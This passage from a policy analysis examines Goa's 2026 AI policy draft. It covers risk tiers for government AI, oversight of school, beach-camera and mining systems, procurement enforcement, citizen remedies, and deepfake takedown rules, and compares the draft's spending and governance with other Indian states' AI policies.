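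Those mistakes would be common even if the software were fairly accurate. If 20 of 1,000 pupils will drop out, and the software identifies 16 of them but wrongly flags a tenth of the others, it will list 114 pupils, 98 of whom would have stayed in school anyway. This is acceptable if a flag leads to a friendly talk or free tutoring, but it could do harm if teachers start to treat those pupils as likely failures. The assessment should therefore examine what the school does with the list as well as its accuracy.

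The draft would also require developers to report how well a system works for different groups. A model that predicts which pupils will drop out, if trained mostly on pupils from towns, might miss at-risk children in fishing villages, and an average accuracy figure would not show this.

### Cameras on the beach

The draft proposes cameras with computer vision (software that interprets images) at busy beaches. They would look for swimmers in distress, rip currents, unattended luggage and "public disorder", and automatically alert lifeguards, the coastguard and emergency services.

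These functions could belong to different tiers. Crowd management is medium risk, while law enforcement tools are high risk. Detecting a drowning swimmer also meets the definition of high risk, because it influences decisions about safety. The draft doesn't explain how to classify a system with several functions. Applying the highest tier to the whole system would be safest, since the same cameras and footage serve every purpose.

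The cameras would need a Human Oversight Plan whatever their tier. If they count as high risk, they would also first need an approved impact assessment and have to meet the other two conditions. A person should confirm an alert about disorder before the police respond, because software can easily mistake a noisy wedding party for a fight. For a possible drowning, the lifeguard should get the alert at once, because a false alarm does little harm and a delay can be fatal.

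The cameras would also film everyone on the beach, and the draft's limits on surveillance are inconsistent. The chapter on responsible AI promises "prohibitions on mass surveillance" without defining the term. An annexe says the chapter prohibits mass surveillance "without lawful basis, proportionality, and documented human oversight". The first version sounds like a complete ban, but the second would allow mass surveillance that met the three conditions.

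Face recognition is the hardest use to place in a tier. The prohibited tier covers "untargeted mass biometric scraping", which usually means collecting faces or other biometric data in bulk to build a database. It does not clearly cover checking beachgoers' faces against a police watchlist. The annexe rules out face recognition for school attendance, but it states that uses like a project in Uttar Pradesh with 1,000 face-recognition cameras are "to be adopted with strict human oversight and legal safeguards".

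Even a low error rate would affect many people. Goa had 10.8 million visitors in 2025, or about 29,600 a day. If the cameras scanned each of them once and wrongly matched one in 1,000 to the watchlist, the police would get about 30 false matches a day.

India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right in 2017 and held that an intrusion needs a basis in law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means. A cabinet policy is not a statute, so a face-recognition programme that relied only on the Goa policy would be open to challenge. Lifeguards don't need to identify swimmers to save them, so the state could avoid most of the problem by forbidding face recognition on these cameras and deleting the footage within a few days, unless the police need it to investigate a particular incident.

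### Mines and public complaints

Mining is one of the clearer cases because the draft classifies compliance monitoring "triggering enforcement" as high risk. If software compared satellite images and found that a pit had spread beyond its lease, an official would have to confirm the finding before the state acted. The four conditions would have to be in place before the monitoring began.

A dashboard that only helps inspectors decide which mines to visit is harder to classify. A mine owner might see an inspection as the start of enforcement, while the department could call it routine planning. An impact assessment would be worthwhile in either case, because the software can do as much damage by missing a polluting mine as by wrongly flagging a compliant one.

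The draft's satellite system covers "approved mining activities" in the Western Ghats, the mountain range along Goa's eastern side, and the dashboard covers mining leases. The monitoring may also miss illegal mines elsewhere, although satellite images are well suited to finding them.

Software that reads public complaints and sends each one to the right office fits better in the medium-risk tier than the low one. A department might classify it as an internal productivity tool and put it in the low tier, but that tier excludes systems that directly affect citizens. If the software sent a complaint about a contaminated well to the roads department, the delay could make people ill. Software that ranked complaints by urgency or closed them automatically should be high risk.

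The draft requires only that a medium-risk complaint sorter be classified and meet the general rules on data and purchasing before it is used. The state could also have staff check a random sample of complaints each week. The new channel for complaints about AI would be part of the same grievance system, so the sorting software might also route complaints about itself. Those complaints should go straight to a person.

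### Enforcement through purchasing

The Government of Goa planned to enforce these rules mainly through its contracts. The Infotech Corporation of Goa Limited (ITG), the state-owned company that handles technology purchases, would put standard clauses in every AI tender. The clauses would require a risk classification, an impact assessment, model documentation, audits and incident reporting. Suppliers would also have to disclose any processing outside India and estimate their systems' energy use.

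This is practical because a company that wants the contract must agree to the clauses. If it later breaks them, the state can withhold payment, end the contract or bar the company from future tenders. Withholding payment is probably the most useful penalty. Ending a contract may also hurt the department, since a hospital that depends on the software cannot replace it immediately.

Any AI purchase above ₹10 lakh would also need a Technical Assessment Memorandum. The draft does not describe the memorandum's contents, but it would presumably examine whether the product works and is worth the price. Price is a poor guide to risk. A clinic could buy triage software for ₹3 lakh without a memorandum, while an expensive tool for searching old files would need one. A department could also avoid the requirement by splitting a ₹16 lakh project into two ₹8 lakh contracts. The IT Department should require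 the memorandum for every high-risk system and count related purchases together.

Some systems may not go through a tender. Departments can build their own software or accept a free trial, and Sarvam AI's offer to develop citizen services jointly with the Government of Goa might also proceed without one. A high-risk system from such a partnership would still have to meet the four conditions, but the standard tender clauses would not apply automatically. The state should include those clauses in every agreement, whether or not it pays the supplier.

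Audits are the main check after a system goes into service. An outside auditor would audit high-risk systems every year, and might do so again after a serious incident. The state would appoint its panel of auditors between April 2027 and March 2028, so a system that started in early 2027 might not have its first audit for a year or more.

To save suppliers money, the state would accept audits based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Such an audit can show that a company has sensible procedures for testing its products, but not that a particular diagnostic tool works on patients in Goa. The state should accept the audit as evidence of a supplier's procedures but still require a separate test of each high-risk system.

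The penalties also apply to suppliers and not to departments. The draft sets no specific consequence for an official who starts using a benefits system without an approved assessment. The simplest remedy would be to require ITG to withhold approval of the purchase until it has seen the assessment. For systems built in-house, the Finance Department could hold back the money.

### What a citizen could do

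A farmer might lose a subsidy because software misread a satellite image of his field. Under the draft, AI could not be the only basis for that decision, and he would be entitled to a human review and an explanation. He could also use the AI complaints channel.

The farmer would first have to know that the department had used AI. Chatbots must identify themselves as AI, but the draft does not expressly require a rejection letter to mention that software contributed to the decision. It also sets no deadline for the review and does not require a different officer to carry it out. The department would measure how long complaints take but has no target. Nothing in the draft would restore the subsidy while the farmer waits or compensate him if he is right.

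He could also request the records of his case under the Right to Information Act 2005, and the department would normally have 30 days to reply. The Act also requires public authorities to give reasons for administrative decisions to the people affected. However, a supplier might object that details of its model are a trade secret.

From May 2027, the DPDP Act will let people correct inaccurate personal data. This would help if the department had recorded information incorrectly, but not if the software produced a bad result from correct data. The Act does not provide compensation either.

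The farmer's last resort would be the High Court, which can cancel an unlawful or arbitrary decision. He would probably need a lawyer, and the fees could easily exceed the value of the subsidy. The policy might help his case, because he could argue that the department broke its own published rules, but it would not give him the same rights a statute would.

A national law may eventually improve his position, but in October 2026 the national government was still planning a consultation paper as the basis for regulating AI, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). Goa could act sooner, at little cost, by adding a notice about AI to every rejection letter and giving a different officer 30 days to review the case.

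### Who is in charge

The Goa AI Advisory Council would be the highest body, meeting at least once a quarter. It could approve budgets, issue guidelines and review progress. A council may already exist, since NDTV, in its summary of the Goa AI Mission's 2025 launch, said one had been formed.

Under the draft, ministers and officials would hold 13 of the council's 23 seats. Industry associations and startups would have five, and universities and engineering institutes three. The last two would go to representatives who include at least one woman and one person from a marginalised community. The draft has no conflict-of-interest rule, so a startup founder on the council could help approve the budget for a programme that might buy the founder's product.

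The council would receive the yearly report on the state's AI programmes and an index of how ready each department is for AI. The list of documents for the council does not include the separate Responsible AI Report, which would cover incidents and compliance with the purchasing rules. The council could therefore know in detail how quickly departments are adopting AI without having a detailed account of what has gone wrong. The IT Department should submit both reports to the council together.

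Most of the daily work would fall to three other groups:

- The IT Department would coordinate the policy, receive the documentation of high-risk systems and publish the yearly reports.
- The non-profit company behind the Goa AI Lab, also called the Goa AI Mission, would handle international partnerships as well but have no role in enforcing the safeguards.
- A senior officer in each department would coordinate its use of AI, submit a yearly adoption plan and make sure that its systems comply with the policy.

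From 2027, every new online government system would need an "AI Readiness Declaration" covering where AI could improve the service and whether the data could support it later. The departmental officer would have to approve the declaration before the purchase could proceed. This would make the officer's job difficult, because refusing to approve a risky system would delay the adoption plan that the same officer had submitted.

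The draft also gives important duties to a Goa AI Authority, which would publish the Risk Classification Schedule and the purchasing framework, and keep a register of impact assessments for systems capable of producing deepfakes. The chapter on institutions does not mention the authority, but the timetable schedules its creation by executive order in 2026 and the budget includes its staff. A table of responsibilities qualifies its role with the words "once constituted".

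The draft does not specify the authority's head, members or powers, or whom it would report to. The authority could be a separate office with its own experts, or a few officials inside the IT Department. An executive order could create it quickly, but a later government could abolish it just as quickly. Until it exists, another body must publish the schedule, and the IT Department is the obvious candidate.

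### Can the promoter also be the police?

The IT Department is supposed to attract AI companies, support startups and persuade other departments to use AI. Hindustan Times reported that Khaunte presented plans to use AI across public services at the October launch, and that the policy aimed to turn local problems into opportunities for startups. According to the Government of Goa, he described the state at an earlier workshop as "empowering startups, creating capital support".

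The same department would help decide whether these systems were safe enough to use. Suppose an audit found that a chatbot from a local startup was giving pensioners wrong advice. Suspending it would protect the pensioners but also hurt a company the department had supported and lower the department's count of working AI systems. Even honest officials might be tempted to delay the suspension by a few months. ITG, which would enforce the contract, comes under the same department.

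There are still good reasons to involve the department. Goa is small and has few people who understand both AI and government purchasing. A separate regulator would compete for the same staff, and a regulator without technical knowledge might approve everything or block harmless projects. The department can also correct problems early if it sees a system's documentation before anyone buys the system.

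But it should not make the final decision on high-risk systems. India faced a similar problem in telecommunications, where one government department both ran most of the telephone network and set its prices. In 1997 Parliament moved price-setting to a separate regulator. A smaller body would be enough for Goa. A panel under the chief secretary, the state's most senior civil servant, could approve impact assessments and choose the auditors. It could include a doctor, a lawyer and an independent engineer, and meet once a month.

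The panel would also need the power to suspend a system and a duty to publish its decisions. Without these, the IT Department could ignore its advice when a project was politically important.

### What the cabinet kept and what has already begun

It is unclear how many of these checks are in the approved policy. Business Standard's report on the launched version covers training, business support and school laboratories, but not risk tiers or impact assessments. The cabinet's November 2026 announcement focuses on the five schemes, none of which is specifically for government use of AI. However, the infrastructure scheme would give public bodies some computing power, and its sandbox could continue the draft's planned trials in tourism, fisheries, health and citizen services.

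The full policy may still include the safeguards, since announcements usually focus on money and benefits. But departments are already starting projects that would need them.

Goa Medical College, the state's main public teaching hospital, will soon have AI-based treatment facilities, according to a 23 November 2026 report by the Marathi-language outlet Pudhari News. The cabinet had approved the policy three days earlier. Under the draft, any facility that helps diagnose patients or decide their treatment would be high risk. The college would need an approved assessment and an oversight plan before using such a facility, and its security controls would have to meet a standard that may not exist yet. The college could publish its assessment before treating the first patient, and other hospitals could use that assessment as a model.

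The Tourism Department began even earlier, inviting companies in July 2026 to design, finance, build and operate a "sovereign" AI tourism platform as a public-private partnership, according to The Navhind Times' *Goa tourism to get AI boost* (2026). The platform would offer visitors a personalised experience. The project also includes two heritage-themed cruise vessels for about 200 passengers each, with "intelligent visitor management systems".

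The draft classes visitor management as medium risk, but personalisation could involve collecting a great deal of data about where tourists go and what they buy. The partnership could also weaken the state's main penalty, which is withholding payment. If the private partner finances the platform and earns its income from tourists, the state may have little or nothing to withhold. The department would then need other powers in the contract, such as fines and the right to take over the platform.

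The department invited proposals ten weeks after the draft's release and three months before the policy's launch, so the tender may not include the standard AI clauses. The department can still add them before signing the contract, which will be much easier than renegotiating after the platform opens.

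## Measures against deepfakes

The risk tiers deal mainly with the government's own use of AI. The Government of Goa's draft also has a chapter on people who use AI to deceive or humiliate others. The chapter covers deepfakes, including fabricated text.

The chapter lists six dangers. Most would apply to any Indian state: intimate images made without the person's consent, fraud with cloned voices, fake statements by election candidates, impersonation of officials, and misrepresentation of local culture. The sixth, harm to tourism, is more specific to Goa, which depends on visitors. A fabricated video of a murder on a popular beach could spread within hours and deter them.

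The IT Department said intimate images need "the most urgent response". But the draft includes no Goan case or police figure for any of the six dangers, so it doesn't show how common they are. A yearly Deepfake Harm Report, due from 2028, would break complaints down by type of harm, victim, platform and outcome. The police could publish a count of past complaints much sooner, which would help the state decide how many officers it needs.

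### What national law already covers

Most measures against deepfakes come from national law. The Information Technology Act 2000 criminalises identity theft and the publication of obscene or sexually explicit material, and the national criminal code covers defamation and cheating. Someone who posts a sexually explicit deepfake can get up to five years in prison for a first offence.

The draft lists the DPDP Act among the laws under which police would register criminal cases, but that Act creates no crimes, only financial penalties that the Data Protection Board imposes. The list also omits the section of the Information Technology Act 2000 on cheating by impersonation through a computer, which fits voice-cloning fraud best.

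The duties of social media platforms come from national rules made in 2021. MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), from the national IT ministry, took effect on 15 November 2025 and mainly restricted who could order a removal. The amendment kept the time limit for removals at 36 hours and did not mention AI labels, although the draft cites it as the source of platforms' duties to label AI content and remove flagged content within three hours.

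The ministry introduced the three-hour limit and the labels in a later amendment, notified on 10 February 2026 and effective from 20 February, according to *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a summary on the national government website Vikaspedia. The confusion may have started on 22 October 2025, when the ministry notified the first amendment and, as the law firm JSA (2026) noted, published a draft of the second.

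The IT Department also seems to have misread an abbreviation. In the national rules, SGI stands for "synthetically generated information", but Goa's draft expands it as "Significant Grievance Indicator". The February rules had been in force for ten weeks when the draft went online.

The three-hour duty exists, whatever its date. Junior IT minister Jitin Prasada confirmed the shorter limits to the lower house of Parliament in August 2026, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). The next day, *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) wrongly described them as proposals.

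The February rules cover realistic audio and video that could pass for a real person or event. They are narrower than Goa's definition because they do not require labels on fabricated text. The largest platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools, and prominently label anything they confirm is synthetic. Singh reported that an earlier version would have required the label to fill 10 per cent of the picture. The ministry later proposed keeping the label visible throughout a video, according to Chambers' *India tightens oversight on AI generated content under IT rules*.

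### A complaint from start to finish

Under the draft, a woman in Goa who finds a fake intimate video of herself on social media could report it through the national cybercrime helpline, 1930, or website. Her complaint would go to a Deepfake Victim Support Desk in the Goa State Cyber Cell, the police unit for online crime, where women officers would handle cases like hers.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit | Latest time in this example |
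|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the complaint | Support desk | 24 hours (draft) | Tuesday, 9 am |
| Ask the platform to remove the video | Support desk | 48 hours (draft) | Wednesday, 9 am |
| Remove it after a valid government notice | Platform | 3 hours (national rules) | Wednesday, noon |
| Update the victim on the investigation | Police | 7 days (draft) | The following Monday |
| Remove it after her own complaint to the platform | Platform | 2 hours (national rules) | Monday, 11 am |

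The last row is the most important for the victim. The national rules give platforms two hours to act on a complaint about nudity, sexual acts or impersonation, and she can complain to the platform directly. If she relied on the state, the video could stay online for 51 hours without anyone missing a deadline. The draft does not mention the two-hour rule.

The rule also lets another person complain on the victim's behalf. The desk's officers should therefore help the victim file the platform complaint during the first call and save a copy of the video and its web address as evidence. The police can investigate afterwards and take the time they need.

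The draft would give a deepfake victim immediate access to legal aid through the Goa State Legal Services Authority, and to counselling if she needed it. She would not have to reveal her identity publicly to get help or bring a case. This would help, because fear of exposure stops many victims from going to the police. But the police would still need her name, and the draft does not explain how they would keep it out of documents that the accused or the press might see.

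Intimate images would also come under a separate Rapid Response Protocol, a "24-hour escalation pathway" between the IT Department, the Cyber Cell and the platforms. The phrase could mean that someone is on duty day and night, or that the request goes out within 24 hours. If it means the second, a complaint about an intimate image would have two deadlines, and the department should adopt the shorter one.

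### Who can order a removal

An ordinary officer at the support desk could not trigger the three-hour limit. Under the 2025 amendment, a binding notice must come from a court or an authorised government official of at least joint secretary rank, or a director where the government has no joint secretary. A police notice must come from a specially authorised officer of at least deputy inspector general rank. A notice must state the legal basis and the exact address of the material, and a department secretary must review all such notices every month. The ministry said it introduced these conditions to ensure "senior-level accountability" (Press Information Bureau, 2025).

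A small police force has few officers of that rank. If the only authorised officer is unavailable, the desk can send the platform a request but not a binding notice. Goa should authorise at least two officers and have one always on call. It could send the notices through SAHYOG, a national portal for removal requests described in IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026).

Even a valid notice covers only the addresses it lists, so the police must find every copy that other users have posted. They cannot easily reach copies shared in encrypted messages, and a website abroad may ignore the notice. A platform that disobeys may lose its legal protection for users' posts, but the victim or the state would still have to take it to court.

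Goa's planned advisories to platforms would carry less weight than a notice. According to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026), the national ministry may soon require platforms to comply with its advisories and guidelines. The proposal would not cover advisories from a state.

### The risk of removing too much

Three hours is very little time to judge whether a clip is a deepfake, a joke or real footage. Singh reported concerns that platforms would rely on automated systems and take down parody and political comment. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, has also criticised the rules on who can order removals, arguing in Scroll's *Centre amends IT Rules* that the 2025 amendment would "entrench opacity".

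Platforms should put speed first when removing intimate images, because the harm is severe and hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to post them. The case for speed is much weaker for deepfakes that target "public officials, or tourism infrastructure". The draft would have the state ask platforms to remove these too, and the same government would decide which clips to report. A video of sewage on a beach might be genuine, but a tourism official would have an interest in calling it fake.

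The national test for removal gives some protection here, because a notice must identify an unlawful act and bad publicity is not unlawful. A false video of a crime might threaten public order, but a fake picture of an overcrowded beach probably would not. When a fake could harm tourism, Goa would usually do better to publish a quick denial with evidence than to seek removal. If a video appears to show a crime, the police can check whether it took place.

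The draft recognises the value of satire, film and AI dubbing, and promises not to restrict creative uses that are lawful and clearly disclosed. It could add a public list of the state's removal requests, without victims' details, because the planned harm report would cover complaints but not necessarily requests the government initiated.

### Elections and Kerala's example

For elections, the IT Department took Kerala as its model. The State Election Commission there requires labels on AI-generated campaign material and the removal of deepfakes within three hours during elections. According to the draft, Kerala has enforced the rule in local polls.

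Its use in Goa would be limited, because a state election commission runs only village and municipal elections. The Election Commission of India runs Assembly and parliamentary elections, and since May 2024 it has told parties to take down deepfakes within three hours of learning about them. Goa's next Assembly election is due by March 2027. The draft gives only the year 2027 for the Rapid Response Protocol, so the protocol could easily come after that election.

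The national rules of February 2026 also give platforms three hours to remove content, at any time of year, so Kerala's removal requirement is less distinctive. Its requirement that parties and candidates label their own material would be more useful to copy. Goa's State Election Commission could adopt that requirement before the next local elections, without waiting for the rest of the framework.

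A notice's usefulness still depends on how quickly someone sends it. If a fake recording of a candidate withdrawing from the race appeared the evening before polling, a notice sent 48 hours later would come after the vote.

### Rules for the government itself

Under the draft policy, state departments would label any official video, press release or announcement that they produced or edited with generative AI. Chatbots would identify themselves as AI at the start of every conversation. By 2027, tenders for generative AI systems would require support for watermarking (a hidden signal in the output that software can detect), and suppliers would have to disclose which parts of a product use generative AI. State-accredited media organisations would also have to disclose their use of generative AI.

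State bodies, publicly funded bodies and their suppliers could not fabricate a real person's words or actions without informed consent. They also could not imitate the voice or appearance of officials, police or health authorities, except in an official campaign that clearly disclosed the imitation. These bans support the prohibited tier but do not cover political parties, so a minister's party could publish a fake clip of an opponent without breaking the policy, even though the minister's office could not.

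The policy also bans using "Goan citizens' biometric or facial data" to train generative AI without explicit consent. This goes further in one respect than the DPDP Act, which generally does not protect personal data that people have made public themselves, such as photos on an open social media page. But read literally, the ban leaves out tourists and residents from other states. Beach cameras would film them too, so the ban should apply to everyone whose face the state records.

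### Provenance marks and detection

The draft relies on provenance marking, which records a file's origin when it is created, and detection, which estimates whether AI produced a file of unknown origin.

Goa would use C2PA, a provenance standard from a coalition of technology and media companies. When a department exports a video, its software calculates a short code from the contents, attaches a record of the tools and edits, and signs both with a secret key. A viewer's software recalculates the code and checks the signature. If someone has changed even one frame, the codes no longer match.

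A signed record proves who signed a file, not that its contents are true. The record is also lost if someone films the screen, and platforms often delete it. When The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with such a record to eight large platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told viewers that it was not real. India has since barred platforms from allowing the removal of AI labels and metadata, according to News On AIR's *Govt sets 3-Hour deadline for social media platforms* (2026). This should help if the government enforces it.

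The bigger problem is that people who make malicious deepfakes will not sign them. Goa planned to mark only official content that involves AI, so neither a genuine video of the chief minister nor a forgery would have a mark. The state would get much more from C2PA by signing all its official videos. Journalists could then treat a missing signature as a reason to check a video.

Detection does not need the maker's cooperation. A detector learns from many real and fake examples and scores how likely a new file is to be fake, but it often fails on fakes from newer tools or on compressed copies. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested open-source detectors on deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of accuracy, the detectors scored 50 per cent lower for video, 48 per cent lower for audio and 45 per cent lower for images than on older tests. Commercial detectors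 did better but fell short of human forensic experts. Generators have improved since, so a detector that Goa buys in 2027 will need regular testing and updates.

CCIA (2026), a lobby group for technology companies, argues that it may be impossible to determine whether AI produced a particular output. Its members would have to comply with the labelling rules, so it has an interest in stressing the difficulty, but the test results support much of its argument.

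The draft sensibly classes detectors as high risk when the police use them to authenticate evidence or identify suspects. A wrong score could discredit a genuine recording of a bribe or help convict an innocent person. The police should treat the score as a lead and look for other evidence, such as the original file or a witness.

Deepfake detection matters least for intimate images, because platforms must remove them on complaint whether they are real or fake. The support desk should therefore never make a victim wait for a test result.

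### Who would pay

The draft's budget line for deepfakes would cover the detection tool, police training, the support desk, advice for tourists and the rapid response system. The cabinet set aside no share of the money for this line or for the other safeguards. Business Standard's report on the launched policy did not mention deepfakes. The support desk, the protocol and the detection tool therefore have no known funding.

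Public education is the measure most likely to get money from the schemes. The draft would make deepfake awareness a compulsory part of AI Ready Goa and of AI lessons in Classes VI to XII, but the AI Ready Goa module is not due until 2028, so people who earn their certificates before then could miss it. The department could include an hour on cloned voices and fake investment videos from the start of the scheme. Tourists would get a safety advisory in five languages, including Portuguese and Russian.

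Keeping one officer on duty at the support desk at all times would take about five people. At an assumed ₹10 lakh a year each, they would cost ₹1.5 crore over three years, or 0.6 per cent of the policy's total outlay. The state may not need to buy its own detector. IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules, Trains 11 Lakh* (2026) reported that the national government had approved 13 projects, including the detection tools Saakshya and AI Vishleshak and a tool for detecting fake voices in real time. Goa could ask to test these on Konkani speech, which few developers are likely to have included.

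Several other measures need almost no money. The IT Department could tell the developers of its chatbots to add a disclosure, put the watermarking clause into tenders, and issue a simple government order requiring labels on official videos. The draft allows until 2027 for the tender clause, but the state is already buying AI systems.

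## Comparison with the AI policies of other Indian states

Kerala's election rule is one of several ideas that Goa took from other states. In an annexe to the draft, the Government of Goa compared its policy with those of four states and listed AI projects in nine. It said it had modelled its departmental AI officers and data store on Telangana's, and its crop advice app on Kerala's.

Goa was fairly late to adopt an AI policy. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a research group at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, lists ten states and territories with a dedicated AI policy or mission, starting in 2020. Kawale (2026), in *Multiple states roll out independent AI policies to drive investment, jobs*, put the number at only five in April 2026. The counts differ mostly because the research group includes narrow documents, such as the Kerala High Court's rules for district courts.

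The table compares Goa with two states that approved policies in 2026 and three that started earlier. Goa's entries on government AI and the body in charge come from the draft.

| State | Training | Computing | Business support | Rules for government AI | Body in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goa (2026) | 50,000 people by 2030 | About 100 GPUs | Up to 600 small firms, plus startups | Four risk tiers, with assessments and audits for high-risk systems | Council under the chief minister; IT Department |
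| Maharashtra (2026) | 200,000 people | At least 2,000 GPUs | 20 per cent subsidy for 5,000 small firms; ₹500 crore venture fund | Ethical AI framework planned | Three committees |
| Chhattisgarh (2026) | 600,000 students and 150,000 government employees | 100 data labs | Over 300 startups | None in the cabinet announcement | Not named in the cabinet announcement |
| Telangana (2024) | 500,000 people by 2027 | Subsidised access | Shared software, data and cloud services for startups | Centre for Responsible AI | Advisory council; an AI officer in each department |
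| Tamil Nadu (2020 and 2024) | A focus area, without a number | State company planned | ₹50 crore deep-tech fund | Ethics policy and scorecard | State e-governance agency, with a non-profit company planned |
| Odisha (2025) | A core aim, without a number | Advanced labs at four institutes | Pilot funding and mentoring | Data governance and measures against bias | AI Taskforce and AI Cell |

### Public money and hoped-for investment

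Maharashtra hopes to attract ₹10,000 crore of investment and more than 150,000 jobs by 2031, Mhamunkar (2026) reported in *Maharashtra Approves AI Policy 2026 Targeting ₹10,000 Cr Investment*. The investment target is 40 times Goa's outlay, but most of it would not be public money. The clearest public commitment is ₹250 crore, the state's half of a venture fund for AI startups, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Maharashtra approves AI policy with Rs 100 billion investment target*.

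Chhattisgarh's ₹500 crore is easier to compare with Goa's ₹250 crore because it is the outlay for a whole programme. The state's cabinet approved the five-year outlay in August 2026, according to IANS's *Chhattisgarh Cabinet Approves Rs 500 Cr AI Mission, BEML Plant* (2026). Goa's money covers three years, so the yearly averages are much closer than the totals, at ₹100 crore for Chhattisgarh and about ₹83 crore for Goa.

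Tamil Nadu started with far less money. An order by the Government of Tamil Nadu (2024) put the cost of its AI Mission at ₹13.93 crore for the first two years.

The next table divides these sums by the population at the 2011 census, India's last completed count.

| State | Public money | Period | Average per year | Population | Per resident per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chhattisgarh | ₹500 crore | 5 years | ₹100 crore | 25.5 million | ₹39 |
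| Goa | ₹250 crore | 3 years | ₹83 crore | 1.46 million | ₹571 |
| Maharashtra (venture fund only) | ₹250 crore | About 5 years | ₹50 crore | 112.4 million | ₹4 |
| Tamil Nadu (first phase of its mission) | ₹13.93 crore | 2 years | ₹7 crore | 72.1 million | ₹1 |

Goa is second to Chhattisgarh in average yearly spending but first per resident, at nearly 15 times Chhattisgarh's level. Chhattisgarh's population has probably grown faster since 2011, which would widen the gap a little. Goa's lead would shrink if it spent slowly. But even if it spent only the ₹10 crore (₹69 per resident) that IT minister Rohan Khaunte announced for the first quarter, its FY27 spending per resident would still exceed Chhattisgarh's yearly average.

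Maharashtra's figure is certainly too low, because the state will also pay for subsidies, training and computing. Renting 2,000 GPUs all year at the national programme's price would cost about ₹114 crore, raising the state's spending to around ₹15 per resident per year. Even the full ₹10,000 crore of hoped-for investment would be about ₹178 per resident per year, less than a third of Goa's public spending per resident.

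The table omits Telangana and Odisha for lack of a comparable figure. Kawale reported that Telangana's chief minister announced a ₹1,000 crore "fund of funds" in 2025, which puts money into other investment funds that then choose the companies, but it is for startups in general. Tamil Nadu's ₹50 crore fund, which Angel One's *Tamil Nadu Government Bets Big on Deep-Tech and AI* (2026) reported in August, also covers more than AI. Including it would add ₹7 per resident even if the state spent it all in one year.

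Goa's AI budget looks generous per resident because the state's population is small, but the total is not large. Spending per resident is a good measure for training and subsidies, whose cost rises with the number of people or firms. It is misleading for a language model, which costs about the same to build for one million speakers as for 100 million. The national government's IndiaAI Mission spends only about ₹17 per resident per year, based on the five-year budget given by the Press Information Bureau, but this pays for a pool of GPUs that Goa could never afford.

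### What the money would buy

Goa's training target equals 3.4 per cent of its residents, compared with 2.9 per cent in Chhattisgarh, 1.4 per cent in Telangana and 0.2 per cent in Maharashtra.

Goa should be able to offer better courses than Chhattisgarh. If Chhattisgarh spent its entire ₹500 crore on training, it would have about ₹6,700 for each of its 750,000 students and employees. Goa's training share is ₹30,000 per person, although not all of it is for courses. Chhattisgarh's design has one advantage, which is that it sets separate targets for students and government employees. Goa could set separate targets for students, officials and other workers to show whether the scheme reaches adults.

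The Centre for Society and Policy found that most active states include training in their policies, but few define who will be trained, for which roles, or how to measure success. It warned that training could remain a "numbers-driven activity". The criticism also applies to Goa's certificates, which are undefined. Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing, supported the Centre's research, but this criticism does little to serve the company's interests.

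Maharashtra plans 20 times as many GPUs as Goa, but Goa would have almost four times as many per million residents (69 against 18). A Goan startup might therefore find it easier to get time on a GPU, but a company training a large model needs hundreds at once, and only Maharashtra's planned facility would have enough.

Maharashtra's and Goa's subsidies for small firms are similar. Maharashtra would pay 20 per cent of the cost of adopting AI, while Goa's draft offered 25 per cent of capital costs. A firm with a ₹20 lakh project would get ₹4 lakh in Maharashtra and ₹5 lakh in Goa, if all the costs qualified and Goa's approved policy kept the draft's rate. Goa would also reach far more firms relative to its population, about 411 per million residents compared with 44 in Maharashtra.

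Goa is in a weaker position on startups. Maharashtra plans 12 incubators offering up to ₹1 crore per startup, with extra incentives for enterprises led by women, Mhamunkar reported. Karnataka also grants up to ₹1 crore to deep-tech startups and had funded 40 of them by early 2026, according to the Government of Goa's draft. These are Goa's only neighbouring states, so a founder in Panaji who needs ₹1 crore could get it by moving to Pune or Bengaluru. Goa has not announced the size of its own grants. Goa would probably do better to offer startups quick access to government customers, because it cannot match its neighbours' funding.

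### Who runs the policies

In October 2026 Maharashtra set up three committees to run its policy, according to Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Sets Up 3 Panels To Monitor AI Projects* (2026):

- A steering committee under the chief secretary sets the direction and meets at least once every six months.
- An executive committee under the secretary of the IT and AI department approves subsidies and reviews progress every quarter.
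- A technical committee checks whether proposals are eligible, recommends suitable ones and monitors approved projects.

A subsidy therefore needs a recommendation from one committee and approval from another. Goa's draft does not specify who would approve a small firm's AI plan, and a similar two-step check would be easy to add. However, Goa's advisory council would have ten members from outside the government, while the announced members of Maharashtra's steering committee are all officials.

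Maharashtra's committees came six months after its cabinet approved the policy on 29 April. Odisha took ten months, from approving its policy in May 2025 to issuing the operational guidelines in March 2026. Goa's cabinet approved its policy on 20 November 2026. If Goa also took six months, its approval process would be ready around 20 May 2027, after the end of FY27 and a state election. Goa has an advantage because its cabinet approved five schemes together with the policy, but the state still needs people with the authority to approve applications.

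Odisha's guidelines create a taskforce to set strategy and an AI Cell, inside the state's computer agency, to carry it out. The cell would have its own developers to build prototypes and adapt AI tools to local languages, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Odisha government issues operational guidelines for AI policy implementation*. Goa's draft relies more on outside suppliers. A few developers inside the IT Department would help it evaluate what those suppliers offer.

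Tamil Nadu is already reorganising its two-year-old mission. According to DT Next's *AI vision company to commercialise Tamil Nadu's AI assets*, the state plans to turn the mission into a non-profit company, the legal form Goa chose for its AI Lab, and to create a separate commercial company that could run computing facilities and own shares in projects. Goa could learn from this before it sets up its own company, especially how to keep commercial investments separate from public programmes.

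### Is Goa the only state with its own language programme?

In a table in the draft, the IT Department claimed that Goa is the "only state with a dedicated, mandated regional language AI programme". The same row lists a Telugu model in Telangana, a Tamil model in Tamil Nadu, Odia language work in Odisha, and Hindi and dialect tools in Rajasthan.

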